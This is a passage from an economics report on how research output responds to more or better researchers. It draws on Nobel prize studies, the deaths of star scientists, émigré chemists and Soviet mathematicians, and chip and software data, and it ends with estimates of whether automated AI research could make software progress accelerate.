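The evidence on other prizes is mixed. Bhattacharya, Bollyky and colleagues (2023), in *Resting on Their Laureates?*, matched winners of the medicine Nobel with winners of the Lasker Award, another leading medical prize, who worked in the same field and were born within ten years of them. In the decade before the prize, the laureates published about one more paper a year than the Lasker winners, and by ten years after it they published about one fewer. Li and colleagues compared laureates in all three sciences only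 with their own records in the four years before and after the prize. They found no significant change in the number of papers, but the papers' average impact dropped by 11 per cent in the year after the prize and recovered by the fourth year. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues, whom Borjas and Doran cite, found that economists published more after winning the John Bates Clark Medal. Borjas and Doran suggest that the Clark committee may be picking people whose best work is visibly still to come.

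### Comparing Nobel discoveries from different decades

In 2018 Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and pick the more important one. They wanted to know whether prize-winning discoveries had been getting better. A physicist might have to choose between the neutron and the cosmic background radiation, the faint afterglow of the early universe (an example from their article in The Atlantic, quoted by the blog Nanopolitan, 2018). They then calculated how often each decade's discoveries beat those of other decades.

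Matt Clancy's *Science is getting harder* reports that physicists rated the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics emerged, above all others, and that the ratings broadly declined after that. Chemists and medical scientists preferred discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century to those from the first, but their ratings showed no obvious trend within the second half. Collison and Nielsen inferred from evidence like this that science has "slowed enormously per dollar or hour spent", in a passage reprinted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*.

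The results in physics fit that inference easily, because the winners got worse while the field grew. Chemistry and medicine take an extra step, which Clancy supplies. The number of scientists and papers rose substantially between 1950 and 1980, so committees had more candidates to choose from and the winners should have improved. By the same arithmetic as before, if the pool of equally promising candidates had quadrupled, a later winner should have beaten an earlier one four times out of five. The ratings show nothing like that. (Respondents who disagree or guess will pull any result towards an even split, so the true shortfall may be smaller.)

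Only 93 of the roughly 1,000 physicists Collison and Nielsen approached replied, covering 1,370 pairs of discoveries, according to The Wolf Report's *Is science stagnant, a rant*. The post is hostile, but its point about missing answers is fair. Respondents skipped pairs that included a discovery they didn't know. Unknown discoveries are probably less important on average, so skipping them raises the scores of the decades that had the most of them.

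Hindsight could also favour older discoveries, such as the neutron, because they have had longer to prove useful and every student learns about them. But hindsight should have the same effect in every field, and chemists and medical scientists rated discoveries from the later half of the century higher. Hindsight is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline in physics.

The choice of fields is a more serious problem. Nobel categories have barely changed since 1901, so a survey of Nobel discoveries leaves out most of what scientists have learned in newer subjects such as computing. If talented people moved from physics into those subjects, physics could decline while science as a whole did not. The survey is evidence about returns in three old disciplines, and one of them, physics, had an extraordinary run in the 1920s that might not have been repeated at any level of funding.

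The survey also stops at the end of the 1980s, because few later discoveries had won by 2018. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes Collison and Nielsen's count of only three prize-winning discoveries in physics since 1990. That count looks too low, because Bose–Einstein condensates (1995), the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998), graphene (2004) and gravitational waves (2015) had all won by then. Still, the delay between discovery and prize has clearly grown. Before the 1970s, about 90 per cent of the papers behind each year's prizes were less than twenty years old, but by 2015 the share was nearer 50 per cent.

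Scientists disagree about the reason. Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries* reported that Santo Fortunato, one of Li's co-authors, suggested physics was "running out of fundamental discoveries". The astrophysicist Martin Rees drew the opposite conclusion, according to National Geographic (2014). Committees may be working through a backlog of good work before its discoverers die, in which case more recent discoveries will win later and the 1980s may come to look better than they did in 2018. Clancy doubts this, because committees still act fast when they think a discovery matters enough. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won in 2020 for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, less than a decade after the main discoveries. But committees could award a few prizes quickly and still have a backlog.

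### Returns to quality and to quantity

Prizes support the view that researchers differ greatly and that the differences last. Future laureates stood out within five years of their first paper, long before a prize could have brought them grants or attention. Like the publication counts from Brookhaven, this is good evidence of the gain from replacing a typical researcher with a better one, but not of what a field would gain if all its researchers were that good.

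Because prizes are scarce, they also make top ability look rarer than it is. Borjas and Doran argue that the 52 Fields Medals awarded by 2013 cannot have recognised even half of the great achievements in modern mathematics. Robert Langlands never won one, although he founded a research programme that made the work of at least two medallists possible. If there are already many people near the top, one more adds less than a list of winners would suggest.

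The number of prizes is no evidence about the returns to adding researchers. The pairwise survey is weak evidence that these returns were low, at least in physics, chemistry and medicine before 1990. Even if the survey is right, it can't show whether extra researchers duplicated one another's work (a low λ) or the remaining discoveries became harder (a low φ). Distinguishing these explanations requires a case in which a field suddenly gains or loses researchers while its problems remain as hard as before.

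## Scientists who died, were dismissed or emigrated

Able scientists usually move to promising subjects and thriving departments, so a department that hires a star and then flourishes might have flourished anyway. Sudden deaths, political purges and the collapse of a state remove or relocate scientists for reasons unrelated to the promise of their research. Economists can therefore estimate what these scientists added at the margin by comparing the colleagues, departments or fields affected with similar ones that were not.

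A star scientist's publication count doesn't measure how much the field would lose without the star. It leaves out the papers that colleagues wrote thanks to the star, and the papers that rivals would have written in the star's absence. Suppose a star writes ten papers a year, helps colleagues write three more and discourages rivals from writing six. The field would lose only seven papers a year if the star disappeared.

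### Deaths of leading life scientists

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly and unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. They came from a pool of 10,349 scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, who stood out for their grants, citations, patents or honours. On average, the 112 died at 57, after publishing about 140 papers.

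The study follows 5,267 faculty members at American medical schools who had co-authored papers with these scientists. Azoulay and colleagues matched almost all of them with a scientist who had worked with a star who lived. The matches had careers of similar length, similar output up to the year of the death, and a similar history of working with their star. The study gives more weight to papers in journals whose articles attract more citations.

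After a star died, the co-authors' output fell by about 8 per cent relative to the matched scientists. Part of that is simply the papers they would have written with the star, but their papers with other people also fell, by about 5 per cent. The gap became statistically clear three to four years after the death and never closed. As the average star had 47 such co-authors, a 5 per cent loss for each adds up to as much as two or three co-authors' entire output, on top of the star's own work. (The true total is smaller, because some of the missing papers would have had several of these co-authors on them.)

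Azoulay and colleagues tested several explanations. If the co-authors had lost a partner whose skills they could not replace, those who had worked most closely or most recently with the star should have suffered most. They did a little worse, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the average pair had not written a paper together for nine years. If the co-authors had lost a powerful friend, the damage should have been greater when the star had ties to the review panels of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. It was no greater, and it did not depend on whether the star and co-author had worked at the same institution.

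The quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17 per cent of their output, while the rest lost about 6 per cent. Co-authors of the most heavily cited stars also lost more than others, but the size of the star's grants made little difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the fall in output, because the differences by topic and by citations are both at the edge of statistical significance.

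The study covers only the star's coauthors. Azoulay and colleagues quote Max Planck's quip that science advances one funeral at a time, and they acknowledge that another circle of scientists might expand as the star's shrinks.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died at the height of their careers with fields whose stars lived. After a star died, their collaborators published much less in the field, while scientists who had never collaborated with them published about 8 per cent more. Many of the additional papers came from people who had not previously worked in the field, and a disproportionate number became highly cited.

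A star can therefore raise collaborators' output while keeping other researchers out of the field. Collaborators hear the star's ideas early and can build on them. An outsider with a different approach has to persuade a field whose most respected member may think it is wrong. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a living star, and even after the star died, they mainly entered subfields that were less hostile to outside ideas.

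The two effects can cancel out. Suppose a star's collaborators write 20 papers a year and everyone else in the field writes 80. If the star's death cuts the collaborators' output by 30 per cent, the field loses six papers. If it raises everyone else's by 8 per cent, the field gains about six. The star made every collaborator more productive but had almost no effect on the field's total output. The star did affect who wrote the papers and which ideas they pursued.

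The newcomers must have been working on something else before they arrived, so part of the field's gain may be a loss to neighbouring fields. The deterrent effect probably depends on the star's standing as well as ability. An equally able but unknown researcher might bring new ideas to collaborators without discouraging anyone.

### Dismissals and bombing in Germany

From 1933 the Nazi government expelled Jewish and politically unwanted scientists from German universities. A few years later, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these two events to compare the loss of people with the loss of buildings and equipment. It contrasts departments that lost many scientists with those that lost few, and heavily bombed departments with those that escaped bombing.

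In the short run, losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 per cent of its physical facilities lowered it by 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, the first loss would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and the second to about the 48th. The damage from the dismissals persisted in the long run, but the damage from the bombs did not. Output fell much more in departments that lost stars, because stars attract other successful scientists.

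This is the best direct historical comparison of thinking with equipment, but the longer-lasting effect of losing scientists doesn't prove that people were the scarcer input. How long an effect lasts depends partly on how hard the loss is to repair. A government can rebuild a laboratory in a few years, whereas a department that has lost its leading chemists may take decades to attract others. Waldinger also cautions that research now relies far more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, so the result may not apply today.

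Two of his earlier papers help show where the loss occurred. *Quality Matters* (2010) found that doctoral students did worse when their university lost its star professors. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found that the professors who stayed were no less productive after their eminent colleagues left. This agrees with the American finding that sharing an institution with a star made no difference. It also suggests that the professors who stayed had not been competing closely with those who left, since they would otherwise have gained from the departures.

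The departments' lasting losses must then have come largely from losing the missing scientists' own work and from able people no longer wanting to come. In both cases, the department can lose more than science as a whole does. A dismissed physicist who found a post in Britain or America went on making discoveries there, as did a talented young chemist who chose Zurich over Göttingen. Likewise, a university that hires a star also gains the star's recruits, but some of them would have done equally good work elsewhere.

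Wars still cause losses of both scientists and facilities. Ganguli and Waldinger report in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 per cent fewer papers after the Russian invasion. Around 5 per cent of the most prolific were publishing with a foreign affiliation, and 22 per cent of the top universities had suffered physical damage. These losses coincided with a fall of more than 40 per cent in collaborations with Russian scientists, so it is not possible to tell from these figures how much each contributed to the drop in papers.

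### German chemists in the United States

Some of the chemists who fled Germany and Austria settled in America, and their arrival is a test of what able newcomers add. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) measures their effect with patents, which suit chemistry well because inventors can easily protect a new compound. Physics would have been much harder to study this way, since émigré physicists did much of their work in secret and rarely patented it.

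*German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American economics institute, summarises a study of patenting by American inventors. The study compared patenting in the research fields of German-Jewish chemists who emigrated to the United States with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others, and the increase lasted into the 1950s.

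The chemists who reached America may have been the ones whose fields were already growing quickly there, which would bias the comparison. Moser and colleagues therefore predicted the émigrés' fields from the fields in which dismissed German chemists had worked before 1933. Nazi dismissals did not depend on the needs of American industry, so this comparison should be free of the bias. It also showed a substantial increase.

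The increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés drew into their fields. The inventors already there did not become noticeably more productive. This is encouraging about returns to talent, since a small number of chemists started work that many others took up. But it makes the 31 per cent hard to interpret. If the new researchers would otherwise have invented things in the comparison fields, each move raised patenting in one group and lowered it in the other. In the extreme case, two groups of fields with 100 patents each would show a 31 per cent gap if about 13 patents moved from one to the other, with no increase in the total. At least some of the newcomers were probably new to invention or came from outside both groups, so the real gain was very likely above zero, but the comparison does not show how large it was.

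### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

Soviet and American mathematicians had little contact for most of the twentieth century. The Soviet authorities opened letters from abroad and required special permission to publish abroad, and the two communities came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States.

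Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians in different specialisms. Those who worked on integral equations suddenly had very strong new colleagues and competitors from the Soviet Union, while those who worked on statistics had very few. Hardly anyone had foreseen the collapse, so the Americans could not have chosen their subjects with the newcomers in mind.

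The émigrés were exceptionally able, averaging 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with seven for the Americans already there. They also brought knowledge that Americans lacked. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then found a Soviet visitor who knew a good deal about such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled.

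But the Americans who should have learned most from the newcomers published less. In the 1990s, the quarter most exposed to the influx published about 21 per cent less than predicted without it. Borjas and Doran's estimate that a mathematician lost about a third of their papers is less realistic, because it compares someone whose mix of subjects matched the Soviet mix perfectly with someone whose mix was unrelated to it. Real mathematicians fell well short of a perfect match. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation with the Soviet mix was only 0.63.

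The predictions for papers published per year are these:

| | 1992–1999, predicted | 1992–1999, actual | 1992–2008, predicted | 1992–2008, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter of Americans | 5,062 | 4,015 | 3,880 | 3,351 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | 2,910 | 3,013 |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 | 757 | 1,035 |
| All Americans already there | 9,482 | 8,875 | 7,548 | 7,399 |
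| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 | – | 433 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 | 7,548 | 7,831 |

Chance could explain the difference between the total and the prediction in both periods. Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés' papers filled the gap the Americans left, and that the "mathematics pie" did not grow much. The most exposed Americans also wrote about a fifth fewer papers that ranked in the top tenth by citations, and total citations, including those to the émigrés, rose only slightly.

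They attribute this to a shortage of positions rather than a failure to share ideas. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time mathematicians with doctorates in American departments that train PhD students rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and in the leading departments it fell. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help absorb the Soviet mathematicians, and all of them refused.

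Soviet competition mostly harmed Americans who were early in their careers. It made mathematicians in their first ten years of publishing much more likely to stop publishing, but had little effect on most of their seniors. An early-career mathematician whose university later hired an émigré was about ten percentage points more likely to move, usually to a much smaller department. The few Americans who wrote papers with an émigré avoided the fall in highly cited work, but did not write more of it than before. They may have avoided the fall only because the émigrés chose the strongest partners.

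Evidence from other countries gives the explanation some support. Among the ten largest mathematical communities, output fell more in countries that took in more émigrés, relative to their size and quality, and in countries whose mathematicians published in the most international journals. The second pattern suggests that journal space also mattered, because Soviet mathematicians could compete for it without emigrating. However, ten countries is a very small sample, and the relationships are weaker across all 26 in the study. Israel took in 122 émigrés, or 12 for every 100 mathematicians it already had, yet the estimated loss of output there was smaller than in the United States and could have been zero.

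The estimates for the longer period, 1992 to 2008, are less gloomy than the conclusion. The Americans published about 149 fewer papers a year than predicted and the émigrés wrote 433, so the total rose by 284. The margin of error is wide enough for the émigrés to have displaced no American papers, or as many as they wrote. One interpretation of the central figure is that each émigré took the place of one average American, so the country kept the same number of mathematicians but got better ones. At the American average, 336 mathematicians would have written about 134 papers a year, so this replacement would have raised the total by about 300, close to the estimate. This is only a rough check, because the average includes many people who had almost stopped publishing.

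This limits what we can learn from the episode about the parallelisation parameter, λ, because measuring λ requires a rise in research effort. The number of posts hardly changed, so effort rose much less than the number of able people who wanted to do mathematics. The result is strong evidence that a fixed number of jobs limits the gains from extra talent, but weak evidence that mathematicians working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

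Paper counts can also understate discovery, because if journals have a fixed number of pages, the number of papers can't rise much however many theorems people prove. Replacing weaker papers with better ones would still be progress, and citations are a poor measure of how much. But Borjas and Doran point out that a proof stays true for ever, so a less interesting result that nobody published might have become the foundation of an important one later.

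### Why the chemists' arrival looks more successful

The émigré chemists and the Soviet mathematicians were both highly able and brought knowledge that was scarce in America. The chemists' arrival apparently led to a lasting rise in invention, while the Soviet mathematicians mostly displaced mathematicians who were already there.

The results differ partly because the studies measured different groups. Moser and colleagues counted all American inventors in a field, including new ones, while Borjas and Doran followed mathematicians who had published before the influx. The results are closer for people already in the field, because the chemists' arrival did little for existing inventors either. The two cases differ because new researchers followed the chemists into their fields, whereas mathematics departments could not take on many more people.

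The most likely reason for the difference is that jobs and publication space were more limited in mathematics than in chemistry. The patent office has no quota, so one chemist's patent does not use up space that another needs, and a company that expects to profit from a new dye or drug can hire more chemists to develop it. A mathematics department depends on a university's budget, and its members publish in journals with limited room. This explanation is an inference, because neither study varied the number of jobs while holding the newcomers constant. The two cases also differ in other ways, including the subject and the decade in which the newcomers arrived. Still, the lost posts and moves to smaller departments among American mathematicians are what one would expect if jobs were the limit.

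The deaths of star scientists fit the same pattern. When a leading life scientist died, attention and perhaps resources became available, and newcomers to the field published highly cited papers. When people in a field compete for a fixed amount of attention and resources, a new arrival adds little and a departure can help.

### Olympiad contestants from poor countries

If places are scarce, many talented people may never get one. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, looked for such people among former contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad. High scores predict later success in mathematics, but high scorers from poorer countries were less likely to go into research. Contestants from low-income countries had 34 per cent fewer publications and 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. That works out to about a third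 fewer citations per publication.

Contestants earn their scores before their careers begin, but comparing contestants across countries is still imperfect. Agarwal and Gaule consider whether a high score helps people directly, by raising their confidence or getting them into better schools, but they could not test this for scores. If a good score creates more opportunities in Boston than in a poor country, part of the gap is the score's direct effect. But a teenager who reached the same score with less coaching may be more talented, so the gap may understate how much talent is wasted. Citations are also a biased measure, since American mathematicians heavily favour American papers, as Borjas and Doran found when they compared citations to American and Soviet work.

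Agarwal and Gaule argue that helping talented young people into scientific careers, particularly those from poorer countries, could speed up the growth of knowledge. The evidence shows that these contestants would probably have achieved more in better circumstances. How much the world would gain depends on whether they added to the number of mathematicians or replaced others. If a university gives its only vacancy to a former contestant who will write ten good papers, rather than to an applicant who would have written six, mathematics gains four papers. If it creates a second post and appoints both, the gain is ten, or fewer if the two prove some of the same results.

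### Adding many able researchers at once

All of these shocks were small. The Soviet émigrés increased the number of active mathematicians in the United States by 1.5 per cent, and they wrote only about 12 per cent of the papers even in the fields where Soviet mathematics was strongest. Each of the 112 deaths removed one person. Nobody has observed a tenfold increase in a field's highest-ability researchers within a few years, so these estimates are not a reliable guide to the effects of such an increase.

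These cases suggest which conditions matter. The most hopeful is that of the émigré chemists, where a few people with unfamiliar knowledge opened up work that many others could then enter. Ten thousand newcomers who all know the same things would probably gain less from one another. If everything else stays fixed, a large influx will at first mostly replace weaker researchers with stronger ones. That is worth having, but the gain is the difference between the two groups' output, not the newcomers' full output.

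AI systems doing research would not need professorships, whose scarcity hurt young American mathematicians, but they would need computing power, which could become the new limit. Someone would also have to absorb their results. Borjas and Doran suggest that new research enters a field's knowledge only when the field's leading researchers spend some of their limited time on it, and a large number of good papers would take up that time whether people or machines wrote them.

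## Computer chips: more researchers for each doubling

Research effort grew far more in the computer chip industry than it did in American mathematics when the Soviet émigrés arrived. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, chip companies increased their research effort more than 18-fold, while chips kept improving at about the same rate. Economists often cite this as the clearest sign that discoveries get harder to make, which would hold back AI researchers too. But it is compatible with the fact that chips have one of the highest returns parameters ever estimated.

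In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was growing at a regular rate. Since about 1970 it has doubled roughly every two years, a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. Engineers call this Moore's law.

### Measuring research effort by spending

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared that growth with the research behind it. Companies report their research spending more often than their number of researchers, so Bloom and colleagues added up the chip industry's research spending and divided each year's total by what a highly educated worker earned that year. A company that spent $50 million when such workers earned $100,000 would count as having 500 researchers. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by this number of researchers.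 For chips, it fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, which means it halved about every ten years. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported the 6.8 per cent figure from an early version of the study.

The 18-fold rise combines people and equipment, because money spent on a clean room or a batch of test wafers is counted as if it had paid for researchers. It is also hard to decide whose research to include. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that a narrow measure, such as the people at the leading projects, usually starts from a small base and grows faster than a broad one. They also cite critics who argue that the result for chips depends heavily on this choice. If research effort rose less than 18-fold, for example because the industry had always drawn on outside physicists and chemists, research productivity fell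 less than Bloom and colleagues estimated.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew at steady or slowing rates while research on them rose severalfold. In medicine, new drugs per researcher fell to about a fifth of their 1970 level by 2014. Across the American economy, productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and equipment) grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year.

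The evidence for the whole economy is the weakest. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the same data and could not rule out, at the usual standard of statistical significance, that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Most people have other reasons to believe that research raises productivity, but these figures don't justify that belief.

### Why research productivity can fall while returns stay high

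The returns parameter, r, follows from the knowledge production function when growth is steady. Dividing the pace of progress by the level of technology, A, and writing R for research effort gives

growth rate = θ · R^λ / A^(1−φ)

This stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and the bottom at 1−φ times the growth rate of technology. Setting these equal gives

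r = λ/(1−φ) = growth rate of technology / growth rate of effort

For chips, r is 35 divided by 6.8, or about 5. Research effort doubled about every ten years, and chip density doubled five times in each decade. The same division gives 0.27 for the whole economy, close to the 0.32 implied by Bloom and colleagues' method. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites similar estimates for computing hardware: about 7 over its whole history, and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. It adds that these may be somewhat too high. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

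When growth is steady, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises, whatever the value of r. If r had been 1 for chips, density would have grown by 6.8 per cent a year instead of 35, and research productivity would still have fallen by 6.8 per cent a year. Research productivity fell fast for chips mainly because companies kept hiring researchers, so the speed of the fall is not evidence of steeply diminishing returns. A better measure of diminishing returns is how many times as much effort each doubling takes as the one before, which is 2 to the power 1/r. Each doubling of chip density took about 15 per cent more research than the last, whereas each doubling of productivity in the whole economy would take about nine times as much.

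Data from steady growth determine only r, the ratio of λ to 1 − φ. An r of 5 could mean that λ = 1 and φ = 0.8, or that λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.9. If a company suddenly increased its research effort tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast in the first case and only 3.2 times as fast in the second. The chip record is consistent with both cases because research effort grew smoothly, without sudden jumps.

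### When the technology does the research

Denser chips helped engineers design the next generation, but people still did the research, and the number of researchers grew only as fast as companies hired them. AI research might be different, because more efficient software lets the same machines run more AI researchers.

Forethought explains the consequence with an imaginary AI system that does all the research on its own efficiency and writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same machines can run two copies. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. The second doubling then takes three papers, which the two copies finish in a month and a half. The third takes just over a month, and all further doublings fit within eight months of the start. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the second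 takes six papers and three months, the third takes 18 papers and four and a half months, and progress slows down. Progress is steady when each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last, which is an r of 1. The accelerating example has an r of about 1.7 and the slowing one about 0.6.

No real technology can keep doubling forever, and r must fall to zero at its physical limit. But the example shows why an r of 5 and an r of 0.8 have such different implications for AI, even though research productivity falls in both cases.

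### Four explanations for falling research productivity

The simplest explanation is that ideas get harder to find (φ below 1), in which case AI systems doing research would become less productive too.

Another economist, Benjamin Jones, proposed a different cause in a 2009 paper, *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. Each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add to earlier discoveries, so scientists study longer and specialise more, and they then need larger teams to cover the knowledge a project requires. This could happen even if the problems themselves were no harder. Training an AI model on the literature is slow and expensive, but a company does it once and can then run many copies, whereas every human researcher has to learn the material from scratch. AI research would therefore avoid much of this burden, at least where the knowledge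 is written down.

Duplicated work (a λ below 1) would affect AI researchers at least as much as people, but it can't explain the chip record by itself. If ideas had not become harder to find, an 18-fold rise in research effort would have left the growth rate unchanged only if λ were zero, meaning that the extra researchers added nothing.

The least familiar explanation is that the average ability of researchers has fallen. The share of American workers in research has roughly tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, most of the newcomers were less able, and a count of researchers overstates how much research effort has grown. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate this effect from the distribution of earnings inside and outside research. They conclude that average ability has fallen substantially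 and that much of the decline in research productivity is a side effect of the profession's expansion. That part of the decline should stop when the share of people in research stops rising. The average ability of AI researchers that are copies of one model would not fall as their number grew.

The table shows, for each of these causes, what would happen to chip progress if that cause were the whole explanation and AI researchers of constant quality took over the work. It assumes that the AI researchers have the equipment they need.

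| Only cause of the fall in research productivity | Number of AI researchers stays the same | Number rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Harder ideas | Growth rate halves by the time density has risen 32-fold | Ten times as fast at first, then slowing |
| Burden of knowledge | Steady growth | Ten times as fast |
| Duplicated work | Steady growth | No faster |
| Falling average ability | Steady growth | Ten times as fast |

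All four probably contribute. To the extent that falling ability and the burden of knowledge matter, the historical r understates what AI researchers could do. The correction could be large for chips and still make little difference elsewhere. If falling ability had reduced the true growth of research effort by two percentage points a year, the r for chips would rise from 5 to about 7, but the r for the whole economy would rise only from 0.27 to 0.45. An estimate for all American researchers also may not apply to one industry, because a chip company can hire a good physicist from another field without lowering the quality of the research workforce as a whole.

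### Estimates for software

The most detailed data on software come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Erdil and colleagues converted improvements in its playing strength into the computing time they would save. They measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, where volunteers' computers try out proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. But that method can be misleading when growth is uneven, and Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network to judge positions. A statistical model that allowed for noise and sudden jumps gave an r of 0.83 and a λ of 0.39. The margin of error for r includes values slightly above 1.

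This is the only one of their software estimates with enough data to test whether the measure of effort matters, and it does. The estimate is less useful for judging the contribution of thinking, because the number of tests mostly reflects computing power, and a brilliant proposal needs about as much testing as a hopeless one. Erdil and colleagues also could not account for the possibility that volunteers contribute more when the program is already improving quickly.

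For four other kinds of software, they had little more than the average rate of improvement over a few years or decades, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. Their central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) needs, 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles called satisfiability problems, and 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints. With so little data, the results depend partly on assumptions made in advance. All the ranges are wide, and only the one for satisfiability lies entirely above 1.

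Forethought built on these figures in March 2025, when Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months and that r was probably between 1 and 4. They had raised their estimate of r by judgement, because efficiency measures leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a case in which computing power stays fixed, since AI companies had made all their past progress while increasing their computing power. In a later Forethought study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and a colleague put the median for r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60 per cent.

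*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort by the number of published papers and estimates r at 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for image recognition. Ho and Whitfill distrust this measure because language models have borrowed important ideas from other branches of AI, whose papers the count leaves out. They therefore also measured effort by OpenAI's resources. Its computing budget had been growing about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighted by their shares of spending, these make research effort grow about 3.2-fold a year. AI training became about three times as efficient each year, so r comes out just below 1, about half the first estimate for language models. Ho and Whitfill also warn that if a fixed supply of computing power holds research back, all their estimates of the effective returns drop below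 1.

The newest estimate, from October 2026, is for the efficiency of running AI models, which matters more than training efficiency for how many AI researchers a company can run. Tadepalli estimates that this efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which makes r 1.07. But staff alone is a narrow measure of effort, and if effort grew 3.2-fold a year, as Ho and Whitfill calculate for OpenAI, r would be about 0.8.

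| Software | Central r | Range | Measure of effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess program | 0.83 | 0.5–1.1 | Tests run | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Authors | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | Authors | Erdil and colleagues |
| Satisfiability | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | Authors | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | Authors | Erdil and colleagues |
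| Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Papers | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Papers | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Several | Forethought |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 | Company staff | Tadepalli |

Almost all the central estimates are above 1, but the nine estimates are not independent. Most rely on the same few measurements of efficiency, so errors in those measurements affect them all. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* identifies two errors with opposite effects. Some analyses assume slower software progress than has probably occurred, which makes r too low. They also overlook that some improvements help only when developers train models with more computing power. A company with a fixed number of chips would gain less from those improvements, so this error makes r too high.

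Small differences in r have large consequences. Chan and colleagues calculate that with the values Ho and Whitfill got from counting papers, progress after full automation would become ten times as fast within about 18 months, provided that r stayed that high and nothing else held progress back. Forethought calculates that with an r of 0.7, each doubling of AI software would take 35 per cent longer than the last. If the first took a month, AI software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year, and progress would then slow down.

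In Tadepalli's model, self-sustaining acceleration also requires AI to become more capable quickly enough. Tadepalli measures this by the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, which has recently doubled about every 131 days, and estimates the corresponding returns at 3.45 (range 0.6 to 8.2). Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations that draw each input from its plausible range, and in the rest, the efficiency condition is usually the one that fails. Tadepalli does not treat the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and come from the past. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast AI software becomes more efficient, because published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

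Researchers and computing power have grown together in the historical data, so a better statistical method would not settle the question. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments instead, such as randomly assigning researchers computing budgets of different sizes and comparing how much they improve the software.

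## AI researchers: how much better the best are

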